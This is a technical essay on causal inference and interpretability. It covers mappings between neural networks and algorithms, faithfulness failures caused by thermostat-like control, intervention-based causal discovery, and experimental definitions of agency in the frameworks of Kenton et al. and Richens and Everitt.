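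Geiger and colleagues accept the result and keep the permissive definition, because even a contrived mapping shows how to control the network. But they deny that all such mappings are explanatory. In one of their examples, a circuit computes whether the first pair matches, then computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step. No part of it compares the second pair. But any two of M₁, M₂ and C determine the third, so the circuit's states can be relabelled to include M₂, and the circuit then counts as running the two-comparison algorithm. Under this relabelling, setting M₁ requires rewriting the rule by which the circuit computes its answer.

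Geiger and colleagues consider a mapping good if it helps predict what the network will do with new inputs. An additional experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this view. When they tested the language-model mappings on names that had not appeared in training, the flexible mapping failed on the random network but remained perfect on the trained one. Rotations also did reasonably well on the trained network. Testing on new names separated a network that had learned the task from one that hadn't, but it does not show that new inputs would also separate two algorithms that always give the same answer.

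The simplest policy is to allow only rotations and similar linear mappings. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. Sutter and colleagues consider the evidence for non-linear encoding strong. They add that even linear mappings sometimes score higher on the task than the network itself, so these mappings too may be learning part of the task. They see no principled way yet to balance a mapping's accuracy against its complexity. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that several mappings can connect the same network to the same algorithm.

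### Where the decision is

In a network without randomness, the input already determines the decision, so there is no layer where it becomes settled. Layers differ in how complex a mapping someone needs to find the decision there and change it. "The network decides in layer 12" is therefore a claim about a particular algorithm, the kinds of mapping allowed and a range of inputs. It can be true when only rotations are allowed, but it has no content if any function is allowed.

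Within those limits, swaps can distinguish a coordinate that carries a decision from one that carries a fact behind it. Suppose the umbrella network takes the umbrella only if the forecast is for rain and the calendar contains a walk. It leaves the umbrella at home in two runs, one with a walk but no rain forecast and the other with a rain forecast but no walk. A researcher then copies the value of one coordinate from the second run into the first. If that coordinate carries the forecast, the first run now combines a rain forecast with a walk, and the network takes the umbrella. If it carries the decision, the network still leaves the umbrella at home. The researcher could not use a log of ordinary days to tell which of the two a coordinate carries.

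If the network follows the forecast alone, the forecast and the decision always agree, so both hypotheses make the same prediction about the umbrella after every swap. To tell the hypotheses apart, the researcher would need to observe some other effect of the forecast or change the network's rule.

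## A thermostat: when successful control hides cause and effect

A heating system keeps a room at 20 degrees by cancelling the influence of the weather. The better it does this, the less the room's temperature varies with either the weather or the heating. Successful control therefore removes the correlations an algorithm could use to infer what the heater does.

Let D be the outside temperature relative to its average, with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. An outdoor sensor controls the heating H, which offsets 95% of any change in the weather, apart from random variation u with a standard deviation of 1. H is also relative to its average and counts the degrees it adds to the room temperature T:

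H := −0.95D + u, T := 20 + D + H.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives T = 20 + 0.05D + u. The variances are 25 for D, 0.95² · 25 + 1 = 23.56 for H, and 0.05² · 25 + 1 = 1.06 for T.

| Pair | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| D, H | −0.95 · 25 = −23.75 | −0.98 |
| D, T | 25 − 23.75 = 1.25 | 0.24 |
| H, T | 23.56 − 23.75 = −0.19 | −0.04 |

In the last row, 23.56 comes from the heater warming the room, and −23.75 comes from the heating being high when the weather is cold. The two nearly cancel, so the heating appears almost unrelated to the room's temperature.

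The weak correlation between D and T reflects the causal effect fairly accurately, because while the heater works, an extra degree outside raises the room temperature by only 0.05 degrees. The weak correlation between H and T is misleading, because turning the heating up by one degree by hand makes the room a full degree warmer. With perfect control, H = −D and T is always 20, so T is statistically independent even of the heating that keeps it there.

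### What the PC algorithm makes of the log

The true graph has three arrows, D → H, D → T and H → T. Given the exact probabilities, the PC algorithm keeps all three edges but can't orient any of them. With real data, it needs about 7,500 rows, or 20 years of independent daily readings, to detect the correlation between H and T reliably (by the same standard as for the copied chain).

With 1,000 rows, it misses this correlation 78% of the time. It then deletes the edge between H and T without conditioning on D, and so returns the collider H → D ← T. According to this graph, the heating and the room temperature both influence the weather.

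Conditioning on D reveals the heater's effect. Among days with the same weather, H and T vary only because of u, so their correlation is exactly 1, and each extra degree of heating goes with an extra degree in the room. But this dependence doesn't show that the graph is wrong, because the false collider also implies that H and T are dependent given D. Even the cautious version of the algorithm, which looks for separating sets with and without D, returns the same graph.

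Zhang and Spirtes, in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*, call a failure of faithfulness undetectable if the data are faithful to some false graph. They prove, under the Markov condition and a weak simplicity assumption, that an undetectable failure can occur only if the true graph contains a triangle, as it does here. An analyst who knows that radiators don't change the weather can still reject the result, but that knowledge corrects only the direction of the arrows and doesn't restore the missing edge.

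### Exactness and cancellation

T is an exact function of D and H, and the influences on T nearly cancel. We can remove these two properties one at a time to see which causes the algorithm's error.

We first add independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to T, to represent the effects of open doors and visitors. T is no longer an exact function of D and H, but its correlations with them become even weaker, at 0.17 with D and −0.03 with H. PC makes the same mistake as before. Given D, the correlation between H and T is now 0.71 instead of 1.

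If the heating instead varies at random, H := u, the cancellation disappears. T is still the exact sum of D and H, but its correlations are 0.98 with D and 0.20 with H, and PC returns the correct graph, D → T ← H. The exact relation would matter if the table also included a noisy effect of T, such as a thermometer reading. PC would then remove the edge between T and this effect, as it did with the average of two bits.

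So cancellation removes the edge, though exact dependence can make the edge harder to recover. Without u, if the heater still offsets 95% of the weather, each variable is an exact function of the others. H and T then have a correlation of −1, as if heating cooled the room, and conditioning on D no longer helps because it also fixes H.

Steel (2006), in *Homogeneity, selection, and the faithfulness condition*, treats lack of variation as a separate source of failure and finds it less worrying because a constant column of data is easy to spot. By that reasoning, near-perfect control is more deceptive than perfect control, since an analyst would question a room temperature of exactly 20.0 degrees every day but not one that drifts by a degree.

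### Feedback

Most thermostats measure the room, not the weather. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, argues that such feedback violates faithfulness robustly, meaning that neither more data nor small changes to the system restore the missing correlations. In the simplest example, a controller changes its output O at a rate proportional to the gap between a target R and the controlled variable P, while a disturbance D also acts on P:

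dO/dt = k(R − P), P = O + D.

If R is zero, P equals −(1/k) · dO/dt. Over a long period, a variable that stays within bounds is uncorrelated with its own rate of change, because the integral of x · dx/dt is half the net change in x². O and P are therefore uncorrelated for every working value of k, although each directly influences the other.

It also follows that the covariance of D and P equals the variance of P, so their correlation is the standard deviation of P divided by that of D. This ratio shrinks as control improves. In Kennaway's simulation, the disturbance varied about a hundred times more slowly than the controller responded, and P varied 1/23 as much as D. The correlations were 0.002 between O and P, 0.043 between D and P, and −0.999 between D and O, the two variables with no direct connection.

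Leaving even a small part of the disturbance unmeasured can hide much of the relationship between the variables. O + D always equals P, but when a tenth of the variance of D went unmeasured, the correlation between P and the sum of O and the measured part of D fell from 1 to 0.13. The drop is smaller for the heater with the outdoor sensor. If the log captures 90% of the variance of D, the correlation between H and T given the logged part is 0.49 instead of 1.

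In *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, Weinberger (2023) agrees that such failures are widespread but thinks they do little harm. In a regulated room, turning on an oven changes the temperature briefly but not in the long run. One model can describe the short-term changes and another the settled system, and each can be correct on its own time scale. This explains well how the oven or the weather affects the room. It is less useful to an engineer who wants to know what happens if the boiler fails, because that depends on the link between heating and room temperature that the correlations hide.

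Blom and Mooij, in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, study variables that respond to a lasting change at first but then return to their old values. They show that causal discovery can point edges the wrong way in such systems, and suggest this as one reason why its results on a popular protein dataset don't always match the network that biologists accept.

### Evolved balance and averaged effects

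The standard defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation has probability zero. Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, replies that rational numbers also have measure zero among the real numbers, yet people often encounter them because they don't pick numbers at random. Organisms that couldn't keep their internal state stable died out, so cancelling effects are far more common among the survivors than among all possible organisms.

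Andersen's main example is sea slugs in estuaries, where the tides change the salinity of the water. Two ion pumps together maintain the balance of sodium and potassium in the slugs' muscle cells. According to Andersen, this makes internal salinity independent of external salinity over a range of values, not only at one finely tuned point. The evidence for full independence is weaker than this suggests, because in the passage Andersen quotes, the biologists report that the concentrations of both ions fall at low salinity and rise at high salinity. The cells therefore do carry some information about the water.

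Andersen's other argument doesn't need exact balance. If a process recovers from a disturbance within 50 milliseconds and an instrument samples it every 500 milliseconds, the data will look as if the disturbance had no effect. A researcher who doesn't yet know the causal structure can't tell this result apart from true independence, and so draws the same wrong graph.

*When Dependence Disappears* applies this point to systems whose effects change over time. In its example, a predator population affects prey growth in one direction during recovery and in the other during collapse. If both phases are equally common, the pooled data may show almost no dependence. The paper calls dependence that is too weak to detect in a realistic sample "effective independence", and argues that nonlinear systems produce it without fine-tuning.

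In this example, though, equal time in each phase is a kind of balance. If the effect is equally strong in both phases and one phase takes up 60% of the time, the pooled correlation is a fifth of the correlation within a phase, which may be easy to detect. A test for more than correlation could also detect that large values of one variable go with large values of the other, whatever their signs. The argument is more convincing for systems with many changing states, where no single test is likely to find the pattern.

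### How imperfect control has to be

Steel defends faithfulness by arguing that real control is rarely good enough to hide an effect. A process must push the effects towards cancellation, and their strengths must stay constant once they balance. Steel calls this second condition homogeneity and thinks that societies, organisms and ecosystems seldom meet it. One exception is experiments that disable a gene in genetically uniform laboratory animals, where a second gene may compensate almost exactly.

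We can test this defence on the heater by changing the share of the weather that it offsets:

| Share offset | D with T | H with T | Usual PC output, 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.93 | −0.72 | all three edges, no arrows |
| 90% | 0.45 | −0.24 | all three edges, no arrows |
| 95% | 0.24 | −0.04 | H → D ← T |
| 100% | 0 | 0.20 | D → H ← T |

The defence works up to 90%, in that PC finds every edge, although the correlation between H and T has the wrong sign. But the balance needn't be exact to make that correlation hard to detect. Between 94% and 98%, it stays within about 0.1 of zero, and detecting a correlation of 0.1 takes about 1,000 rows. At 100%, the heating does correlate with the room temperature, but PC misses the edge between the weather and the room instead.

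Homogeneity matters for this heater. If new insulation reduces the effect of the weather on the room by a fifth, the heater overcompensates, and the correlation between D and T changes from 0.24 to −0.6. A thermostat that measures the room would mostly correct for the insulation, because it responds to any remaining error. Steel's argument is therefore stronger against balances that someone sets once than against balances that feedback maintains.

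### Finding the arrows by intervention

*Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) shows that experiments can recover a causal graph even when effects cancel. The experiments use hard interventions, which cut a variable off from its usual causes and give it a new distribution. Suppose the house with the outdoor sensor stands in a climate chamber where an experimenter can set D, and suppose the heater offsets the weather completely, so that H := −D + u.

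The algorithm first intervenes on each variable alone and records which other distributions change. Setting D changes H but not T, setting H changes T, and setting T changes neither D nor H. The algorithm then draws D → H and H → T, and adds D → T as a candidate because a directed path leads from D to T through H.

In the second step, the algorithm tests each candidate arrow while intervening to hold the other possible causes of its endpoint fixed. With H fixed, raising D by five degrees raises T by five, so the arrow D → T stays. The other two arrows also pass, and the algorithm recovers the true graph. If the weather had affected the room only through the heating, T would not have changed with H fixed, and the algorithm would have deleted D → T.

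The method relies on intervention-immediacy faithfulness, the assumption that intervening on A always changes the distribution of its "most immediate children". B is a most immediate child of A if the arrow from A to B is the only directed route between them, either originally or after other interventions have cut the remaining routes. In that case, no other route can cancel A's effect on B. In linear models, a version of the assumption for mean shifts requires only that no single arrow be too weak.

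This assumption doesn't require noise, so the method also solves the copied chain, where changing X has no effect on Z once an intervention holds Y fixed. The method can fail for an exclusive-or, because setting the message doesn't change the distribution of the encrypted text if the key is random.

This method requires many experiments. For n variables, the number of experiments grows with n², and some must set as many as n − 1 variables at once. A restricted version limits how many variables each experiment sets, but it may then keep false arrows.

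Mazaheri and colleagues tested their method on simulated graphs with ten variables and about 25 arrows, using 1,000 observational rows and 1,000 more per intervention. The unrestricted version made about 4 errors per graph when coefficients were between −1 and 1 and interventions shifted a variable by ten times the standard deviation of the noise. This was fewer than either of two other methods that also use independence tests. When the shift was one standard deviation, the methods did about equally well. The new method could also select interventions on several variables at once, whereas the other two used only single-variable interventions.

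In a second test, with coefficients between −0.1 and 0.1, the other methods made 15 to 19 errors, while the new one made about 6 at a shift of five standard deviations. Mazaheri and colleagues present this as a test of cancellation, but a route through two such arrows has an effect of at most 0.01, too small to cancel most direct effects. The result is better evidence that strong interventions can reveal weak links. None of the simulations included a controller. The method also assumes that there are no hidden common causes or feedback loops, so applying it to a room thermostat would require treating the temperature at each moment as a separate variable.

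### Recognising a controller

If D changes H, and H changes T, but D leaves T unchanged, something may be keeping T stable. Kennaway describes William Powers's Test for the Controlled Variable, which starts from such a missing effect. The experimenter disturbs something that should affect a variable by a known physical route. If the variable barely moves, the experimenter looks for something else that changed in the opposite direction, which may be the controller's output. The disturbance must be small and slow enough for the controller to handle.

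A missing effect does not by itself show that control is hiding an influence, because the first variable in a causal chain may have no effect on the last. Zhang and Spirtes discuss an example in which a dog bites a terrorist's right hand, so the terrorist presses a detonator with the left. The bite changes which hand presses the detonator, and pressing it causes the explosion, but the bite makes no difference to the explosion. Holding the middle variable fixed distinguishes the two cases. The weather changes the room temperature when the heating is fixed, whereas the bite still has no effect on the explosion when the hand is fixed.

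Thick stone walls also keep a room's temperature steady, but Kennaway reserves the term "control system" for devices that use a source of energy to hold a variable at its target, so the walls don't qualify. It would be evidence of a control system if the temperature started to vary with the weather when someone disconnected the heating, and settled at a new value when someone changed the target.

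A further question is which fact the system responds to, and the log can't answer it. Suppose a room thermostat sets H to −19 times the measured deviation from 20 degrees, and its thermometer has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.05. Once the loop settles, H is −0.95 times the sum of D and the error. If the random terms are normally distributed, D, H and T then have exactly the same joint distribution as with the outdoor sensor. Experiments tell the two systems apart:

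| Experiment | Outdoor sensor | Room thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Add an electric heater worth 4 degrees | T rises by 4 | H falls by 3.8, T rises by 0.2 |
| Warm only the outdoor sensor by 4 degrees | H and T fall by 3.8 | no change |
| Warm only the indoor thermometer by 4 degrees | no change | H and T fall by 3.8 |

The last experiment resembles Kennaway's example in which a candle next to a thermostat makes the rest of the room colder. The thermostat responds only to the temperature at its sensor, but someone who noticed only that the candle reduced the heating might look for a candle detector.

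The room thermostat therefore fits the description of pursuing a goal better than the heater with the outdoor sensor does, because it offsets kinds of disturbance that its designer never listed. But its rule is fixed, and these experiments don't show whether it would follow a different rule if heating no longer warmed the room. Testing this would require intervening on how the rule comes about.

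## A mouse looking for cheese: identifying decisions by experiment

If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, its thermostat will make a cold room colder. Engineers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases a definition of agency on this contrast. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. The thermostat fails this test by itself but passes when considered together with the process that designed it. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails, because it wouldn't be bigger if the pipe were wider.

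The definition leads to an experiment for identifying which variables are decisions and which are the goals they serve. The experimenter must be able to change each variable and the way it is generated.

### The mouse, the ice and the cheese

A mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row and chooses to move right (D = 1) or left (D = 0). The floor is icy, so its position X matches its choice only with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. The mouse tries to maximise its utility U, which is 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The causal graph is D → X → U.

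Each of these variables has a mechanism variable, written with a tilde. D̃ is the mouse's decision rule, X̃ is the slipperiness p, and Ũ is the probability q that the cheese is on the right. If the mouse moves right, it finds the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which is 0.7. If it moves left, the probability is 0.3. The advantage of moving right is therefore

(2p − 1) · (2q − 1),

and the best move depends only on whether this is positive or negative.

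| p | q | Cheese if it moves right | Cheese if it moves left | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| 0.75 or 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | either |
| 0.5 | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | either |

The basic test compares the first two rows. The experimenter changes q from 0.9 to 0.1 and leaves the ice unchanged. If the mouse's rule changes from "right" to "left", there is an arrow Ũ → D̃. In the third row, a change in the ice also reverses the rule, which gives an arrow X̃ → D̃.

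The mouse needs a way to find out about the change, so Kenton and colleagues imagine placing it on the grid repeatedly, letting it learn from earlier rounds. Changing a mechanism means changing it in every round, while changing an ordinary variable means setting it in a single round after the mouse has finished learning. If the experimenter moves the cheese only once, the mouse will go right as usual, and this doesn't count against its being an agent.

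Repetition also explains why the arrow Ũ → D̃ seems to run backwards in time, from the cheese to a move that comes before it. The cheese in one round influences the rule the mouse follows in the next. Kenton and colleagues derive such an arrow from a model of two successive rounds by leaving out the events of the first round and merging each mechanism with its later copy.

### The two algorithms

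The first algorithm finds the mechanised causal graph, which contains both the ordinary variables and their mechanisms:

1. Take two variables, W and V, and hold all the others fixed by intervention. Change W and see whether the distribution of V changes. Repeat this for every combination of fixed values, and draw W → V if V ever responds. Do the same for every ordered pair.
2. Check that every ordinary variable has exactly one mechanism pointing at it. If not, stop.
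3. For each arrow W̃ → Ṽ between mechanisms, make everything that W directly affects ignore its causes. If Ṽ still responds to W̃, mark the arrow as terminal.
4. For each marked arrow, make everything that V directly affects ignore its causes. If Ṽ still responds to W̃, remove the mark.

Step 3 separates what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. With q = 0.5, the mouse's position does not affect whether it finds the cheese, so changes in the ice no longer affect its rule. The arrow X̃ → D̃ is therefore not terminal. U has no further effects to cut, so Ũ → D̃ is marked as terminal. Step 4 checks that the rule responds because of what the decision can achieve. With p = 0.5, the move does not affect the position, and changing q no longer affects the rule, so the mark stays.

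The second algorithm turns these marks into labels:

1. For each terminal arrow W̃ → Ṽ, label V a decision and W a utility.
2. Label every other variable a chance variable.
3. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect their mechanisms, directly or through others.

For the mouse, D is a decision, U is its utility and X is a chance variable. In a system where no mechanism responds to any other, the algorithm finds no decisions and no agents.

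### What the guarantee assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms return the correct labels under five assumptions:

- each agent's decisions can affect its utilities, these links hold the agent's variables together as one group, and no two agents share a utility;
- after any change to the mechanisms, every agent chooses optimally in every situation;
- agents break ties in a fixed order, so the mouse doesn't switch sides for no reason when both moves are equally good;
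- only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows;
- the experimenter can make any variable any exact function of its direct causes.

The proof uses the last assumption to show that D is a decision. The experimenter makes each variable on the path from D to U copy the one before it, so that U always equals D. An agent that wants U = 1 must then choose D = 1. The experimenter next reverses the last link, so that U equals 1 − D, and the agent must switch to D = 0. A chain of exact copies in the data causes the PC algorithm to make errors, but here it makes the agent's response as clear as possible.

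The theorem depends heavily on the fourth assumption, which comes close to stipulating that whatever adapts in this way is a decision. The theorem therefore can't be evidence that the definition captures what people mean by "agent". It shows that the experiment recovers the right structure if agents are the only things that adapt. Under weaker conditions, the algorithms still find any decision whose agent knows about the changes and cares enough to respond, but they may also label other variables as decisions.

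### Exact policies and exact definitions

The trained mouse always moves right, so a log of its moves has no variation from which to infer their effects. An experimenter who can set D directly doesn't need that variation. Like the intervention-only method for the heater, the first algorithm works without noise in the data.

Experiments can even separate the three identical columns of the umbrella program: the forecast F, the computed value C and the umbrella's position D. Suppose the program learns its rule from experience and its utility is the owner's comfort. An experimenter who sets each variable while holding the others fixed finds F → C → D. The experimenter then changes the conditions so that an umbrella makes the owner less comfortable when it rains, perhaps because of strong winds. The program's rule for C changes, but the weather service still forecasts as before and the motor still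 copies C. So C is the decision, and F and D are chance variables. If the program can't learn, none of these variables is a decision, though a model that includes the programmer may contain one.

Kenton and colleagues describe their causal graphs as faithful by construction, because they draw an arrow exactly when one variable's equation depends on another variable. Faithfulness of the distribution is a different property, and the three identical columns violate it. Step 1 compares distributions rather than equations, so fair noise that nobody can adjust may hide an arrow, as a random key hides a message. The algorithm finds D → X even if the mouse normally slips half the time, because it also tries other values of p.

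The method fails when one variable is by definition a function of others. To test whether HDL directly affects heart disease, step 1 would have to change HDL while holding both LDL and total cholesterol fixed, which is arithmetically impossible. Kenton and colleagues therefore advise modellers to choose logically independent variables, so that no value of one rules out a value of another.

A modeller can easily violate this advice when defining a utility. If U represents whether the mouse eats cheese, an experimenter can change it separately by handing the mouse cheese in an empty square. But if U is defined as 1 when the mouse and the cheese are in the same square, nobody can change U without moving one of them. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) avoids this problem by treating a utility as a function of the ordinary variables instead of a node in the graph, on the grounds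 that the relation is constitutive, not causal.

### How the choice of variables changes the labels

Someone also has to give the algorithms a list of variables, and the labels depend on that list. In one example from Kenton and colleagues, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds the thermometer, and its readings are either correct or not.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
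|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | blueprint | correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | thermometer | correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer |

If people started measuring temperature on a different scale, the designer would draw a different blueprint. In a model without the blueprint, the same experiment shows only that the factory would produce a different thermometer, so the thermometer is labelled the decision. Kenton and colleagues consider all three descriptions reasonable. Likewise, if the model of the umbrella program leaves out C, the umbrella's position becomes the decision.

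The number of agents the algorithms find can also depend on which variables are in the model. In actor-critic learning, a common design in reinforcement learning, one component (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) predicts the reward of each action. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action, and the critic's utility is the accuracy of that prediction. If the experimenter changes how actions affect the world and holds all other mechanisms fixed, the critic's rule changes but the actor's doesn't. The algorithms find two agents in this model. If the model includes only the action, the resulting state and the reward, they find one agent that pursues reward.

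This matters when people use such graphs to predict what a system will try to influence. A graph that treats the critic as the only agent implies that the system has no incentive to influence the state or the reward, but in practice it tries to influence both. In another example, a recommender system maximises the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than actual clicks. An earlier analysis concluded that such a system has no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that if its designers fitted the model to past clicks, the way users respond to recommendations affects the predictions and, through them, the system's policy. The ordinary causal graph is the same whether or not the model was fitted this way, so the difference shows only in the arrows between mechanisms.

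When the first assumption fails, the labels can be wrong. If a robot and a human share a utility, the second algorithm merges them into a single agent. It can also miss an agent. Suppose A's decision affects only B's utility, and B's decision affects A's utility. A can benefit from its own decision rule only if B adapts to that rule, so the algorithm labels A's decision a chance variable. Kenton and colleagues believe that the mechanised graph is correct in both cases and that the errors come from how the second algorithm assigns labels from it.

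Arrows between mechanisms also limit other methods of causal discovery, many of which assume that the mechanisms in a system are unrelated. Methods that infer the direction of causation from the shape of a function, for example, make this assumption. According to Kenton and colleagues, the assumption fails for any decision rule and for any mechanism that the rule responds to. It therefore fails for policies that suit their inputs, such as the fly's response to contrast.

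### Objections and replies

In online discussion of the paper, critics focused on the division between ordinary variables and mechanisms. One argued that the definition works well once someone has drawn this division, but that physical systems don't come with one. It isn't obvious, for example, whether a spinal reflex is a policy, or whether an ant that fights for its colony is responding to a representation of what the fight will achieve. One of the authors replied that the derivation from repeated rounds supplies a natural division if one knows the ordinary variables. On this view, evolution would have produced other reflexes in other surroundings, so a reflex gets its agency from evolution, much as a thermostat gets its from its designers. The author hoped to find a separate definition for "proper agents", which adapt by themselves.

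The reply is consistent, but it means that almost anything shaped by selection or design counts as an agent if the model includes enough of its history. Someone who wants to know whether a particular program will adapt after its release needs the version of the test that leaves out its training. Kenton and colleagues note that most policies learned by reinforcement learning would fail that version, because they are frozen once training ends.

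Another critic objected that people can change their policy in response to a single event, whereas the method assumes that mechanisms stay fixed within a round. Other people can foresee such a change and take it into account. Modelling this would require arrows from ordinary variables to mechanisms, which the first algorithm rejects as an error.

Some also doubted that the method was practical, since the number of experiments grows quickly with the number of variables. The author suggested grouping variables to reduce that number, and expected the grouped system to still show whether there is any agent, though not how many. The author also said that the work's main value is conceptual, because an experiment that someone could run in principle clarifies what a claim about agency means. That seems fair, since the paper's examples are thought experiments with no data from real systems.

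### Learning about the environment from an agent's choices

An agent that adapts to changes also reveals something about the world it adapts to. *Summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition that an agent can keep its utility high under many disturbances only if it knows how the direct causes of its utility work, how the causes of those causes work, and so on. Richens and Everitt (2024) turn this intuition into a theorem in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*.

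Their investigator knows the list of environment variables and the agent's utility function, but observes only the agent's policy. The investigator can apply local interventions, which change a variable's value by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables, such as setting a bit to 1 or flipping it. The investigator can also mix interventions by applying one with probability r and another with probability 1 − r. The theorem needs two further conditions:

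- the decision doesn't influence any environment variable that affects the utility;
- no single policy is optimal for every distribution of the environment.

For almost all environments of this kind, the optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable upstream of the utility.

Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* gives an example of how an agent's choices can reveal probabilities. The agent chooses a bit D and gets utility 1 if D equals a hidden bit A, and 0 otherwise. The investigator wants to know whether another bit, B, influences A. In fact, the probability that A is 0 is 0.7 if B is 0, and 0.1 if B is 1.

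1. Set B to 0. The agent chooses D = 0.
2. Find an intervention that makes the other choice better. Setting A to 1 does this.
3. Apply the first intervention with probability r and the second with probability 1 − r. D = 0 now gives an expected utility of 0.7r, and D = 1 gives 1 − 0.7r.
4. Vary r and watch for the point where the agent switches. The two options are equally good when 1.4r = 1, so the switch comes at r = 5/7.

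The investigator doesn't know the figure 0.7 but can work it out from the switch, because the probability that A is 0 must be 1/(2r). The investigator then sets B to 1 and repeats the procedure with "set A to 0" as the second intervention. The switch now comes at r = 5/9, so the probability that A is 1 is 0.9. Since B changes the probabilities for A, and the interventions rule out other routes, B is a direct cause of A.

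Ceriscioli and Mohan point out that the PC algorithm is unsuitable here, because the investigator has neither the joint distribution of the variables nor a sample from it. An optimal policy is also usually deterministic, so a log of choices made under fixed conditions might contain only one value. The investigator learns instead from the conditions under which the choice changes.

The method still works when the environment contains exact dependencies. If A always copied B, the switch would come at r = 1/2 in both experiments, and the investigator would correctly infer a perfect copy. The method also relies on an exact dependency itself. As *proof explained for robust agents learn causal world model* sets out, the utility is a deterministic function of its direct causes, and the investigator must know this function to turn switching points into probabilities. As with the mouse, though, the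 investigator must be able to change each environment variable separately, which excludes variables that are linked by definition.

### Agents that are not quite optimal

Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also consider policies with bounded regret. A bound of δ means that, after every intervention, the agent's expected utility is at most δ below the best possible. The investigator can then recover an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. Conversely, an approximate model with small errors is enough to find policies with small regret.

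In the example with A and B, suppose the agent may lose up to 0.1. It might then switch a little too early or too late, and a switch at 5/7 is compatible with any probability from 0.63 to 0.77. If setting B to 1 only changed the true probability to 0.65, a switch in the right place would be compatible with any probability from 0.585 to 0.715. The ranges overlap, so the investigator couldn't tell whether B affects A. In general, an investigator who draws only the arrows that the bounds establish will draw no false ones, but will miss effects that are small compared with the regret.

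Richens and Everitt tested a simple version of the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a choice between two options and two hidden bits. They illustrate this with a doctor who decides whether to prescribe pain relief to patients who may have either of two hidden diseases. Someone who can cure each disease, but sees only how the doctor's prescriptions change, could work out how common the diseases are and which one causes the other. When the regret was at most 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two options, the procedure found the correct graph in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. However, one hidden bit always caused the other, so the experiment did not test whether the procedure could tell when there was no arrow between them, only whether it could find the arrow's direction.

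Whether robust agents "learn" causal models, as the title claims, also depends on how they adapt. If an agent knows only which intervention has taken place and chooses well immediately, its policy must already contain the relevant causal information. But the theorem also covers agents that adapt by trial and error after each intervention, as the doctor might. Such an agent may get the information from its new experience and never combine it into one model. Whether it has learned a causal model again depends on whether the learning process counts as part of the agent.

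### Agents that change their environment

The first of Richens and Everitt's conditions excludes most robots, the thermostat and the mouse, because they affect their utility by changing something in the world. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove that the main result holds without this condition in their workshop paper, *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. Their algorithm, LearnCID, starts from the direct causes of the utility and works upstream, using the agent's switching points to find each variable's causes and probabilities.

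LearnCID requires the investigator to know the utility function, the direct causes and effects of the decision, and the probabilities of those effects. The decision must also affect the utility directly, for example because acting itself lowers it. Ceriscioli and Mohan also list faithfulness as an assumption, but they describe the Markov condition under that name. In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially with the number of variables.

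The mouse shows why some of this knowledge is necessary. Let K be the side where the cheese is, so that U is 1 if X equals K. An investigator leaves the cheese alone with probability r and otherwise puts it on the left. The cheese is then on the right with probability 0.9r, and the advantage of moving right is

(2p − 1) · (1.8r − 1).

The mouse switches at r = 5/9 for every p above one half, because slipping affects both moves equally. Its choices therefore show where the cheese usually is but not how slippery the ice is. If moving right took extra effort, the mouse would have to weigh that effort against its chance of reaching the cheese, and the switching point would depend on p as well.

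Ceriscioli and Mohan show that, given the required knowledge, one agent's optimal policy can be enough to recover an environment it shares with others, and then to calculate the best policies for those others. They also apply the algorithm to decisions that repeat over time. If the environment follows the same rules at every step, two successive steps are enough. If the rules change, the result may hold only for the period studied. For example, an irrigation system may appear to have no effect on soil moisture in the rainy season, when the ground is already soaked.

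### What choices leave hidden

An agent's choices contain no information about variables that don't influence its utility, and LearnCID ignores them. A variable can also affect the utility without affecting which choice is best. Richens and Everitt's example is U = D + Y, where another variable, X, changes only the spread of Y. However, the highest available D is always the best choice here, so this case already violates their second condition. A better example adds an unrelated term to the hidden-bit game: the agent gets 1 if D equals A, plus the value of its lunch. The lunch adds the same amount to the utility whatever the agent chooses, so the policy contains no information about the lunch or its causes.

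The words "almost all" in the theorem exclude such cases, because a utility function with randomly drawn values would almost never split into two separate terms. This is the standard defence of faithfulness, and it has the same weakness here, because people often design objectives as sums of separate parts, just as they design circuits to copy exactly.

*Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026) suggests further work on agents that are not optimal or whose task involves only part of their environment. For these agents, it may be more useful to ask what they believe about causes, such as which parts of the environment they treat as safe to manipulate. The existing theorems can be about the environment itself because an agent that chooses near-optimally can have few false beliefs that matter to its task.

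The recovered graph also doesn't show how the agent chooses. One program might simulate the consequences of each option while another looks up the answer in a table. If both make the same choices under every intervention on the environment, an investigator who sees only those choices will recover the same graph from both.

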